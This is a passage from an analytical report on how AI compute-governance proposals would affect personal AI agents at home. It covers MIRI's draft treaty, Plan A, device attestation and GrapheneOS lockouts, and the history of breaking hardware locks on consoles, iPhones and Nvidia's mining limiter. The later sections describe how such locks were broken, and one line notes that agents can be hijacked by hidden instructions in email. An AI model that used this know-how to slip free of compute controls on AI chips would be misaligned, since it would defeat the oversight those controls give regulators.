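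### A treaty that counts computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the training of more capable models but lets people keep using existing ones. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits.

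The most important limit for owners is on clusters. Any group of chips with a combined speed above that of 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility, and governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to such facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work together on one job. The monitoring could include remote deactivation, so a cluster above the limit might be subject to a full override.

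The draft has no blanket exemption for gaming cards. Its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs, and possibly other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. One of the drafters said in an online discussion that the gap between H100s and top consumer GPUs is probably less than tenfold. This is consistent with their TPP figures, by which an H100 is only 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090. In the same discussion, a drafter accepted that any ban would affect consumer GPUs first, and thought that losing the best ones would be tolerable but losing ordinary laptops would not.

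Most homes have far less computing power than the threshold of 16 H100s. An owner would need 38 RTX 5090s to cross it, and these would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a dozen ordinary American wall sockets can supply. The eight linked DGX Sparks that can run Muse Spark Open have the computing power of at most two H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. The 38 gaming cards would cost much less, about $76,000 at their launch price of $2,000 each, but would still be an unusual purchase for a household.

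The treaty's other limits apply to training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lowest limit, and a single RTX 5090 would take about nine months. Fine-tuning a model on an owner's files takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than 1/5,000 of that limit.

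The draft treaty does not limit running a published model at home. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. But they write that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. The treaty would therefore leave home agents unrestricted only if it took effect before such a model existed.

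New cards are a harder case than existing ones. One article lets small groups of chips stay where they are, but another has inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. Taken literally, this would leave no new AI chips for homes. Whether an RTX 5090 counts as an AI chip under these rules would depend on an annex that nobody has written. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind stacked beside the processor. The RTX 5090 has the circuits but uses a cheaper kind of memory.

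The drafters suggest that the 16-H100 threshold might also have to fall to eight, or 19 RTX 5090s. If the head of the technical body saw a security risk, the change could take effect at once and last 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it.

### Plan A's treatment of homes

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the earlier forecast *AI 2027*, published Plan A as a year-by-year account of how governments might get safely to 2040, and nobody has drafted it as a bill. *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a best-case story in which America makes only good choices, meant as a minimum standard for judging other policies.

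*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) defends a set of proposed rules on AI chips. Chip factories, large customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell AI chips. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to halt the chips in data centres.

Ordinary devices would be exempt at first. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. No government could do that secretly, so there is little reason to regulate these devices in 2026. The risk of secret training would grow if AI set off an economic boom and factories began making far more consumer hardware.

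Plan A suggests two measures if consumer chip production seemed to be heading for about twice its current level. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments limit total production and manufacturers trade permits for shares of it. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could also combine the two by capping only unmodified chips. Alexander expects production to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s if there is no boom.

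*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* calls cap-and-trade the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. It would be less intrusive than licensing each buyer, since the maker would hold the permit and the owner would only pay a higher price. But a tight enough cap could raise that price until people couldn't afford a home machine, even if owning one remained legal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, quotes the plan's forecast that a permit for a single robot would cost around $200,000 in 2032, though permits for consumer chips need not cost anything like that.

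Redesigned chips would affect home agents less than the phrase "can't train AI" may suggest. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, a smaller cache slowed reading text, which resembles training, far more than writing it. An owner might therefore get a card that runs an agent slowly and can't usefully fine-tune it. This limit could become an override if the maker put it in firmware, but not if it were fixed in the circuits.

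The provision most likely to affect home agents is that the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search private computers for older models, so Marta could keep Muse Glimmer and any other model released by then. But by 2035 her agent would be running on a model at least five years old, while suppliers' agents ran on new ones. Today the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Many owners would probably rent a supplier's agent instead, even though nobody had interfered with their hardware.

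Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but doubts it would be a large one. Training the latest open models already costs more than $100 million, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Governments may also restrict open models first, because nobody can add safeguards to a copy someone has already downloaded. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods instead of their weights, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. By 2035, according to the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Marta would then have more suppliers to choose from, but no new weights to run at home.

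Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish. A defender of the plan writes in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". If that is right, dropping the ban would weaken the plan less than any other concession to owners of home agents.

The table compares how the proposals would treat four machines.

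| Machine | Huizenga's text | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | Exempt | Below the cluster line | Exempt at first |
| Eight linked DGX Sparks | Exempt as desktop machines | Below the cluster line | Probably exempt at first |
| 38 linked RTX 5090s | Exempt | Must move to a monitored facility | Depends on the definition of an AI chip |
| One second-hand H100 | Exempt in the US, covered abroad | May stay, but any sale needs approval | Resale needs permission |

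### Whether this is ordinary regulation

Alexander wrote the essay to answer critics who called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He compares them to the rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules are annoying, but they haven't turned the country into a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th. It might also raise chip prices by a few per cent, which would be hardly noticeable when the price of computing falls 30% a year. He adds that almost nobody complained when the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities.

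This is convincing for data centres. A company that buys 100,000 chips already deals with planners, power utilities and tax inspectors, and another inspector won't make it much less free. The comparison with drugs is less comforting for individuals, because pharmacies, as Alexander notes, record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. Plan A has no such register for home computers, but anyone who later wanted one could cite the pharmacy database as a precedent.

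Alexander's readers mainly objected that home workstations will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Some people build powerful machines cheaply from old server parts, and they can afford better parts every year. Readers also doubted that anyone can separate AI chips from other chips, since graphics and AI use the same sort of arithmetic. They expected that if regulators set a limit, manufacturers would design chips just below it, people would train AI on those chips, and regulators would then lower the limit. Other readers answered that laws set arbitrary limits all the time, and that a limit with a wide enough margin would not affect hobbyists.

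If the price of computing falls 30% a year, as Alexander assumes, the same money buys about 1.43 times as much computing each year. A $2,000 card would then match an H100 about two and a half years after the RTX 5090 came out, and 16 H100s after about ten years. Gaming cards may well improve more slowly, but a single card could still reach the treaty's threshold in the late 2030s. Reaching it today takes 38 cards and a great deal of wiring.

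The objection holds for a fixed limit on speed, as long as chips keep improving. MIRI's draft aims to stop that improvement by restricting research into faster AI chips, and Scher and colleagues mention consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as something else that could be restricted. These restrictions would keep hobbyists below the limit by preventing them from getting better machines.

The American bills avoid most of the problem because they classify chips by market, so a gaming card's speed doesn't change its classification. Plan A avoids part of it because its trigger is total production, which no single workstation could set off. However, millions of people buying ordinary laptops could trigger a rule that also covered Marta's card, and she couldn't prevent it.

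### How long unlocked machines would last

Suppose a government did require a lock in every new consumer card. The cards already in homes would still lack it. If a fixed share *r* of them breaks or gets thrown away each year, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

With *r* at 15%, this is 0.85<sup>5</sup> = 44% after five years and 0.85<sup>10</sup> = 20% after ten. Out of ten million unlocked cards, 4.4 million would still work after five years and two million after ten. The 15% is only an assumption, and the result depends a good deal on it:

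| Cards retired each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% |

The phase-out of unlocked cards would start only when shops stopped selling them. If that happened in 2033, the middle of Ansari's range for the widespread use of hardware locks, a fifth of the old cards would still be running in 2043. The locks might also slow the phase-out, because people would repair unlocked cards they would otherwise have thrown away.

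The share of computing power from old cards would fall faster than their number, because new cards would be more powerful. If the total number of cards stayed the same and the locked ones were twice as fast on average, the 44% of cards still without locks after five years would provide only 28% of the computing power.

A firmware lock could shorten this process by reaching cards that people already own. But Scher and colleagues point out that "chip owners could simply choose not to update their chips' firmware". If half the owners updated, 22% of the original cards would still be unlocked after five years, and 10% after ten.

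More efficient models would make the old cards more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A small model of 2031 might therefore do much more on an RTX 5090 than Muse Glimmer does now. But someone has to publish that model, and Plan A would end the release of new open weights, so owners would lose most of this benefit even if their cards kept working.

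Gains in training efficiency would also give governments a reason to regulate smaller machines. If efficiency tripled each year, one RTX 5090 could do work that takes 16 H100s today after about three years and four months. Scher and colleagues accept that this trend would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and cite that as a reason to restrict research on training methods. This is a better argument for regulating home machines than any in the export bills, and it gets stronger as the research continues.

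**Chips from other countries** would make a lock less effective if only American companies had to install it. A Chinese manufacturer could advertise a card without one, and buyers who cared about independence would have a reason to choose it. Huizenga's text addresses a similar problem in data centres by letting the Secretary waive its requirements if they harm American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are not covered by them.

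A joint American and Chinese agreement would close most of that gap. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. A country outside the agreement would struggle to replace either company. But a home agent depends more on memory than on the most advanced processor, so a somewhat outdated factory could supply home users even if it couldn't supply a frontier laboratory.

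**Second-hand data-centre hardware** could add to the stock of unlocked machines for a while. Data centres typically replace their AI chips after a few years, and the chips in use today have no licence lock. An H100 bought cheaply in 2030 could run in a home for years, if its owner could cool it and tolerate the noise.

The two international plans would restrict this supply. Plan A would require permission for resale. MIRI's draft would treat a broken or surplus AI chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and would ban the resale of its parts without special approval. It would also require 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, with no exception for private sales.

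Most proposals would put a lock in data-centre chips long before gaming cards, and the lock would still be there when a data centre sold its old stock. If governments allowed resale, an owner who bought one of these chips for its price and memory might therefore have an override at home years before any law applied to consumer cards.

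## Services that refuse modified devices

An owner with an unlocked card could keep an agent running for years, but much of what a personal agent does involves someone else's computer, such as paying a bill through a bank, ordering from a shop, or arranging a time with another person's agent. Each of these services can require the agent's machine to prove what software it is running, and can refuse access if it doesn't accept the result. The agent would still run but couldn't finish the errand, and phone owners have dealt with a version of this problem for years.

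### How a machine proves what it is running

Attestation usually takes five steps:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key in a protected part of the chip. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip adds that fingerprint to a running record. This is called measured boot.
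3. A service, such as a bank, sends the machine a nonce.
4. The protected part of the chip signs a report containing the record and the nonce.
5. The service checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the record with the ones it would expect from software it accepts, and decides what to do.

The record is a single number, *R*, which starts at zero. For each program, with fingerprint *m*, the chip replaces *R* with

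hash(*R*, *m*),

where a hash is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value, so a program that starts late can't hide one that started earlier. Changing one character of the firmware changes every later value of *R*.

Secure boot blocks altered software, while measured boot only records it. Suppose Marta installs her own firmware on her server. The server starts, and her agent works as before. But when her bank asks for a report, the record doesn't match anything on the bank's list. She can't edit the report or sign a new one without the chip's private key, and a report saved before the change has the wrong nonce.

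Marta could forward the bank's challenge to an unmodified machine and send back its answer. To prevent this, the bank can require the rest of the session to use a key that the unmodified machine created and does not release. She would then have to do her banking on that machine.

### Google's checks on Android phones

Google introduced an attestation service called SafetyNet in 2017. According to *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), Google released SafetyNet's successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down completely in January 2025. With both services, Google's software on the phone collects information and sends it to Google's servers, which evaluate it and return a signed verdict. The app's own server reads the verdict and decides whether to serve the user.

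Google (2024) announced that Play Integrity would rely more on hardware, to make it harder and more expensive to fool. The change took effect in May 2025 for phones with Android 13 or later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the new conditions and an estimate of how many passes each verdict would lose:

| Verdict | What the phone must prove | Fall in passes |
|---|---|---|
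| Basic | It is a physical Android device; its owner may have changed the system | About 0.4% |
| Device | Its bootloader is locked and it runs a system that Google has certified | About 0.4% |
| Strong | The same, plus a security update within the past year | About 14.5% |

The bootloader is the program that loads the operating system, and an owner has to unlock it to install a different one.

Google sets the criteria for Play Integrity's verdicts. It points out that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, because developers choose how to respond to a verdict. But when Google redefined the strong verdict, the number of passes fell by about a seventh without any developer changing their code. Services could soften the effect, as Microsoft's Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones, did by putting off enforcement of the new standard until 30 September 2025 (Bennett, 2025).

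### Who gets turned away

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android that people mostly install on Google's Pixel phones. It passes the basic check but fails the other two because Google hasn't certified it.

Google Wallet won't make contactless payments on GrapheneOS. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Europeans can use Curve Pay or their bank's own app, and Australians can use CommBank. North Americans, who make up about 35% of GrapheneOS users by the project's count, have much less choice.

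Other refusals have been temporary. Horne (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that GrapheneOS users again had trouble logging in to the financial app Revolut in August 2026. Volkswagen's app stopped letting some GrapheneOS users control their cars. The company's support team told them that the app relies on "certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

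Customers of the Dutch bank ASN report that its app has intermittently blocked payments through Wero since mid-October. Wero is due to replace the usual Dutch online payment method by the end of 2027. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) notes that the app still opens and shows customers their accounts. Customers can easily mistake a partial refusal like this for a fault.

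Most Android apps don't check whether a device has been modified. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 apps, collected in April 2025, for SafetyNet or Play Integrity code, and about 90% had neither. They found Play Integrity code in 9.3% of apps with at least a million downloads, 2.5% of banking apps, 2% of government apps and 1.2% of games. These figures probably overstate how many apps refuse any device, because many apps contain the code only inside a ready-made component for something else, such as logging in. GrapheneOS calls app compatibility "generally excellent" in its forum guide. But popular apps are the most likely to check, and a refusal can be a serious problem if it comes from the user's bank.

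### Browsers and websites

Websites have mostly done without attestation. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request from a visitor's browser a signed description of the device and software it was running on. 9to5Google listed Google's suggested uses, which included detecting password guessing, fake social media engagement, and cheating in online games. Critics feared that websites would use it to turn away visitors with unapproved browsers or ad blockers. In November of that year, Google (2023) announced that its Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal and that it would start testing a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps early the next year.

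Apple had already built something similar, called Private Access Tokens. When an iPhone visits a website that supports them, it proves to Apple that it is a genuine device and gets a signed token to show the website. The cryptography hides which iPhone the token came from. The website can then skip the puzzle it gives other visitors to keep out bots. WinBuzzer (2023) suggests that Apple's scheme drew less protest because fewer people use Safari, Apple's browser, than Chrome. It probably also helped that people without a token lost only a few seconds.

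Google returned to the idea in April 2026, when it launched Fraud Defense, the successor to its reCAPTCHA puzzles. It includes a challenge that asks visitors to scan a QR code with a phone. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF, Doctorow (2026) argues in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that this is just as bad as the 2023 proposal and will make it much easier for services to block alternative versions of Android. People on ordinary computers also need a compatible phone to pass the challenge.

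For now, Google describes the phone check as an experimental preview and offers picture and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. But AI systems are getting good at solving these puzzles, and if websites drop them, people who can't complete the phone check could lose access.

### Identity apps and unregistered software

Governments have started using the same checks. Consumer Rights Wiki reports that the Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet, which holds official documents, enforces Play Integrity. Users asked its developers to remove the requirement in February 2025. The EU's age-verification app drew similar complaints that July. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a discussion on that project's code site, a user urges the developers to drop plans for both Google's check and Apple's equivalent. People whose phones are refused by a government service can't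 switch to another provider as easily as they could switch banks.

Google is also tightening control over which apps people can install on certified phones. Since 30 September 2026, participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have required developers to verify their identity with Google and register their apps. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will start expanding worldwide in January 2027 and will later cover apps from outside the stores. Registered apps make up over 99% of installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government ID.

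Owners can still install unregistered apps, but they will have to go through several steps and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Someone who wrote an agent app for their family could accept that. The rule applies only to certified phones, so an owner could avoid it by switching to an uncertified system, but the phone would then fail Play Integrity's device check.

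GrapheneOS is threatening legal action. Keverenge reports that the project claims to have identified contractors that block it on behalf of banks and governments, and suggests that they are breaking EU law. *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) adds that the project wants to talk to the US Justice Department and expects Google to start locking Pixel bootloaders, which would prevent anyone from installing GrapheneOS on the affected phones. Doctorow points out that Google has recently lost three federal antitrust cases, but those concerned search, its app store and advertising. The threats over Play Integrity haven't yet led to a ruling.

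### Security or the vendor's approval

Services have good reasons to want attestation. A criminal with a million stolen passwords can try them from thousands of simulated phones running on a few servers. If each attempt needs a verdict from a genuine phone, the attack becomes much more expensive. Attestation also makes it harder to cheat in games with an altered app, or to trick people into typing their bank password into a fake banking app.

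Google's figures suggest that device checks have a large benefit, but they don't isolate the effect of those checks. According to Google, apps that use Play Integrity have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps (quoted by 9to5Google, 2024). But MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps that call Play Integrity also use other defences, and companies that care about fraud presumably do many things differently. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, credits the Fraud Defense system with a 51% average reduction in account takeovers, but that figure is for the whole system, which mostly analyses behaviour.

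GrapheneOS replies that the check tests for a licence from Google rather than for security. According to Keverenge, a phone running Android 12 or older can pass even the strong check without recent security updates, while an up-to-date phone running GrapheneOS fails the weaker device check. Horne notes that Revolut still supports Android 9, which was released in 2018. Google says a certified phone must have passed hundreds of compatibility tests and come with Google's anti-malware software, so certification depends partly on which products the maker includes.

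A bank could accept GrapheneOS without giving up attestation. Android has a separate attestation function that any developer can use, and GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints a bank would need to add to its list. The European Payments Initiative, which runs Wero, reportedly told a customer that this function can't verify the operating system or the app. GrapheneOS says it can verify both. Google says the function lets apps verify the state of the device and how it started, which supports at least GrapheneOS's claim about the operating system.

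Still, a bank that did this would have to make its own list of safe systems and keep it up to date for a small number of customers. Relying on Google's verdict is cheaper. The payments initiative admitted to the customer that its focus on the most popular platforms may exclude people. GrapheneOS users may therefore be turned away mainly because hardly any service loses money by refusing them.

### Shutting out a home agent

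Few services request attestation from home servers today. Play Integrity is mainly for Android, and most gaming cards can't produce Nvidia's hardware reports. But websites are starting to decide which agents to accept. Zhen explains that Fraud Defense customers can allow or block an agent based on its identity, type of automation and risk score. Fraud Defense also supports Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can tell who runs it. Marta's agent could sign requests with its own key, but a shop might accept only keys from a few well-known companies.

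If a shop's website showed the QR code at two in the morning, Marta's agent would have to wait until she woke up and scanned it. The challenge exists to make sure a person is present, so it would stop her agent even if she hadn't modified anything.

Refusals add up when an errand involves several services. Suppose a trip requires an airline, a hotel, a railway, an insurer, a bank and a friend's agent, and each has a 90% chance of accepting her machine. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six accept it is

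0.9<sup>6</sup> = 53%.

Her agent would fail to finish nearly half of such errands, although only one service in ten refused it. The friend's agent might have the best reason to refuse, since it would be sharing the friend's calendar and perhaps home address, and the friend would want some assurance that Marta's machine hadn't been hacked. But attestation can't offer much assurance about an agent, because a hidden instruction in an email can hijack an agent on a machine with standard software without changing the machine's report.

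Exclusion doesn't count as an override, because nobody stops or alters what Marta's machine runs. But it could reach further than an operating licence. It affects cards already in use, since those made before attestation fail the check just as modified ones do. It can also put pressure on owners who decline updates. A government that wanted a licence lock on every card could include it in new firmware and tell banks to deal only with agents on machines with the latest version, much as the strong verdict already requires a recent security update. Nobody would be forced to install the lock, but if Marta kept her old firmware, her agent couldn't pay for anything.

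The simplest way around a refusal would be to keep a cheap certified phone for the bank. Her agent could work out what to pay and to whom, and she could approve each payment herself. Her mail and her model would stay on her own server, but the agent could no longer pay a bill while she slept. Letting the agent operate the phone might not work, because it would have to capture the screen to see what it was doing. Play Integrity can warn an app when other software is capturing the screen or drawing over it, since malware does this.

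She could also switch to another service. Dutch users report that Wero payments work on GrapheneOS through at least two other banks. Switching works as long as each service decides for itself which devices to accept. If they all rely on one company's verdict, or a law requires them to check, no other service will accept her device.

### Checking one's own machine

The same five steps can work for the owner. Marta could record her server's *R* on a day when she trusts the machine, and have her phone send it a nonce each morning. If a burglar, a repair shop or a virus had changed the firmware, the next report wouldn't match the recorded value. GrapheneOS's Auditor app does this for phones. An owner who had installed unusual firmware could still use the check, because she would compare the report with her own list rather than a bank's or Google's.

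This is probably the best use of attestation for someone with an agent at home. It would reveal a change to the firmware or operating system that the agent itself couldn't detect. It would miss a hijacking by email, for the same reason a bank would. It also depends on the chipmaker, since anyone with a copy of the chip's private key could make altered firmware look normal.

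## How long hardware locks have held against owners

If home graphics cards ever required a licence, some owners would try to remove the requirement. No such card exists, so nobody can test how long the lock would hold. But companies have sold locked games consoles and phones for more than 20 years, and hobbyists and pirates have attacked nearly all of them. The chips in these devices start only software that carries the maker's signature, which is much the same defence as Petrie's firmware lock uses.

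The table covers several of these devices and a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining. A break here means a public way to run unsigned software or, for the Nvidia cards, to restore full speed.

| Device | On sale from | First public break | Kind of flaw | Could the maker fix sold units? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 | System software | Yes | Owners who hadn't updated |
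| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (partial), December 2010 (nearly complete) | Disturbed memory, then a signing mistake | Only partly | At first a few experts, later most owners |
| iPhone 4S to X | 2011 to 2017 | September 2019 | Permanent boot code | No | Anyone with the phone and a computer |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Disturbed power supply during start-up | No | A few experts with the 2013 model |
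| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Permanent boot code | No | Owners of about 15 million consoles |
| iPhone XS to 11 | 2018 to 2019 | June 2026 | USB circuitry used during start-up | No | Anyone with the phone and the right equipment |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | System software | Yes | Owners with year-old firmware |
| Nvidia mining limiter | February 2021 | May 2022 | Limiter bypassed by mining software | Only if owners updated | Anyone with an affected card and a Windows PC |

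The iPhone rows include only breaks at start-up, before the phone loads its operating system. Hackers got into many iPhones sooner through ordinary software bugs, which Apple then fixed.

### Whether locks are getting better

Hackers broke most early locks within a year. Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists how long they took to break 12 devices released between 2000 and 2010. They broke six within three months, including the first iPhone after 11 days, and only the PlayStation 3 lasted more than a year. The table includes five locks that went on sale in 2013 or later, and hackers fully broke none of them within a year.

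The Xbox One's lock held longest. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that it lasted over 12 years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a break in March 2026. The console's permanent boot code was only about 19 KB long, and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, Gaasedelen got past this code by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply at two precise moments to cause errors. Each disturbance worked about 1% of the time, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000 tries. Finding the right timing took millions of tries.

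Apple's phones have improved too. The 2019 flaw was in seven generations of Apple chip. It emerged almost eight years after the iPhone 4S was released but less than two years after the iPhone X, so how long a device's lock holds depends partly on how long its maker had been reusing the same code. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) notes that the next flaw of this kind came almost seven years later. It affects only two generations of iPhone chip. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) explains that the previous generation resets a pointer that the affected chips don't, and later chips have a memory protection set correctly.

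Newer locks have tended to last longer, but not consistently. The Switch came out more than three years after the Xbox One, yet its lock lasted 13 months. The median for the five newer locks is just under two years, because those on the Switch, the PlayStation 5 and the mining limiter were all broken fairly quickly. The Switch 2's lock may hold up better. The console went on sale in June 2025, and in July 2026 Notebookcheck reported that hackers could run their own code only inside a single app, which is far short of a full break.

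### What a maker can repair

A device's first program checks everything that loads after it. It has to be permanent, because an attacker who could change it could switch off the checks. But that also means the maker can't fix any mistakes left in it.

The Switch is an uncomfortable example for anyone planning to lock AI chips, because Nvidia supplied its processor. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) quotes the hacker Kate Temkin, who traced the flaw to a "coding mistake" in the boot code of most of Nvidia's Tegra chips. Nintendo had shipped around 15 million consoles by then, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. Nintendo could put corrected chips in new consoles, but those 15 million would remain vulnerable for as long as they worked.

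Flaws in ordinary system software don't last nearly as long. An Xbox 360 update introduced a hypervisor flaw on 31 October 2006. Hackers demonstrated it on 30 December, and Microsoft fixed it on 9 January 2007. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) gave the full details seven weeks after the fix, when they were useful only to people who hadn't updated.

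PlayStation 5 owners have had the same trouble. Di Benedetto (2022) reported in *Modders have jailbroken the PlayStation 5 on year-old firmware* that the first jailbreak let them install copied games but not play them. In 2026 a hacker published a way to run Linux on the console. It works only on models with a disc drive and one of a few old firmware versions, according to Windows Report's *PlayStation 5 Can Now Run Linux, But Only on Specific Firmware*.

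Owners may not be able to get around an operating licence by keeping old firmware. A console that misses its updates can still play the games its owner has, but a locked graphics card stops when its allowance runs out. The key holder could refuse to renew the licence until the card had the latest firmware. The owner would then need a break that worked on current firmware, or would have to get one before the old allowance ran out.

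Makers can also lose control through mistakes in how they sign software. The type of signature Sony used for the PlayStation 3 is in effect an equation with two unknowns, the private key and a random number that should be new each time. Sony used the same number every time, so two signatures gave hackers two equations with the same two unknowns, which was enough to calculate the key. They could then sign software that the console accepted as Sony's.

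Petrie's main security block uses the same family of signatures. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block renewed daily, the key holder would need to produce ten billion signatures a day, and a faulty random number generator could expose the private key. Modern signing software can avoid this by calculating the number used in each signature from the message and the private key. But if the key were exposed this way, the key holder couldn't change the public key wired into chips already sold. Requiring several signers, as Petrie suggests, should make such a failure much less likely to unlock anything.

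### How many owners a break helps

Few owners break a lock even when it is easy to do. *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk to fellow hackers by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), reported about one million users of the main program for running home-made software on Nintendo's Wii. That was 1.4% of the 73 million consoles Nintendo had sold, although the Wii's lock had lasted only a month. Most people had bought a Wii to play games, which it could already do with the lock in place. The share would surely be higher if a lock had blocked something that owners used every day.

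Even fewer owners benefit when a lock is difficult to break. The Xbox One method requires several hardware modifications and works only on the 2013 model. Tyson, a news editor at Tom's Hardware, thinks someone could now build a small add-on chip to automate the disturbances the method uses.

Hardware locks tend to get easier to break as people improve on each other's work. Xbox 360 owners once had to modify the console's hardware to get around its lock. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) reports that a USB stick and the trial version of a game are now enough on every model, even with the latest firmware. This method came more than 19 years after the console went on sale, which was too late for most owners.

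Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a lock on a home graphics card, and ordinary owners waited only 15 months for a tool that removed it. The limiter roughly halved a card's speed when it detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia itself undid the first version by releasing a driver without the limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Miners then found ways to recover up to 70% of the original speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a full unlock for most cards that only required owners to install a program, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. In test results published by ForkLog, one card went from 80 million calculations a second to nearly 117 million.

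An owner looking for such a tool also risks installing malware. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* mentions that an "unlocker" released a couple of months earlier turned out to be malware. If Marta were desperate to restart her agent, she might install something similar on the server that holds all her mail.

A vendor can also act against a device after its owner has modified it. Console makers have long banned modified machines from their online services, but in May 2025 Nintendo threatened to disable such machines remotely, which Fortune (2025) called a new approach. This threat fits the definition of an override because Nintendo would be halting a machine that someone else owned. Remote disabling depends on the console contacting Nintendo, however, and a home agent whose lock had been removed could run without contacting the key holder.

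### Locks that fewer people wanted to break

How long a lock lasts depends on hackers' interest in breaking it as well as its strength. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through OtherOS. Steil argues that this is why the console lasted so long, since the people best able to break it already had most of what they wanted. Sony left OtherOS out of a new model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles through an update in April 2010. By the end of that year, hackers had thoroughly broken the lock. Measured from when Sony closed the console, as bushing and colleagues suggest, the lock lasted 12 months rather than four years.

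Steil's claim that the console might never have been broken if Sony had kept OtherOS seems too strong. IEEE Spectrum's *How Sony's Antipiracy Approach Made It a Hacker Target* describes how the American programmer George Hotz used OtherOS to make the first partial break in January 2010. Permission to run Linux reduced the motive for an attack but also gave attackers a better starting point. Several of Steil's readers also disputed his view that hackers mainly wanted to run their own programs, and said that piracy paid for much of the work. Still, the group that finished breaking the lock in December 2010 gave the loss of Linux as its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

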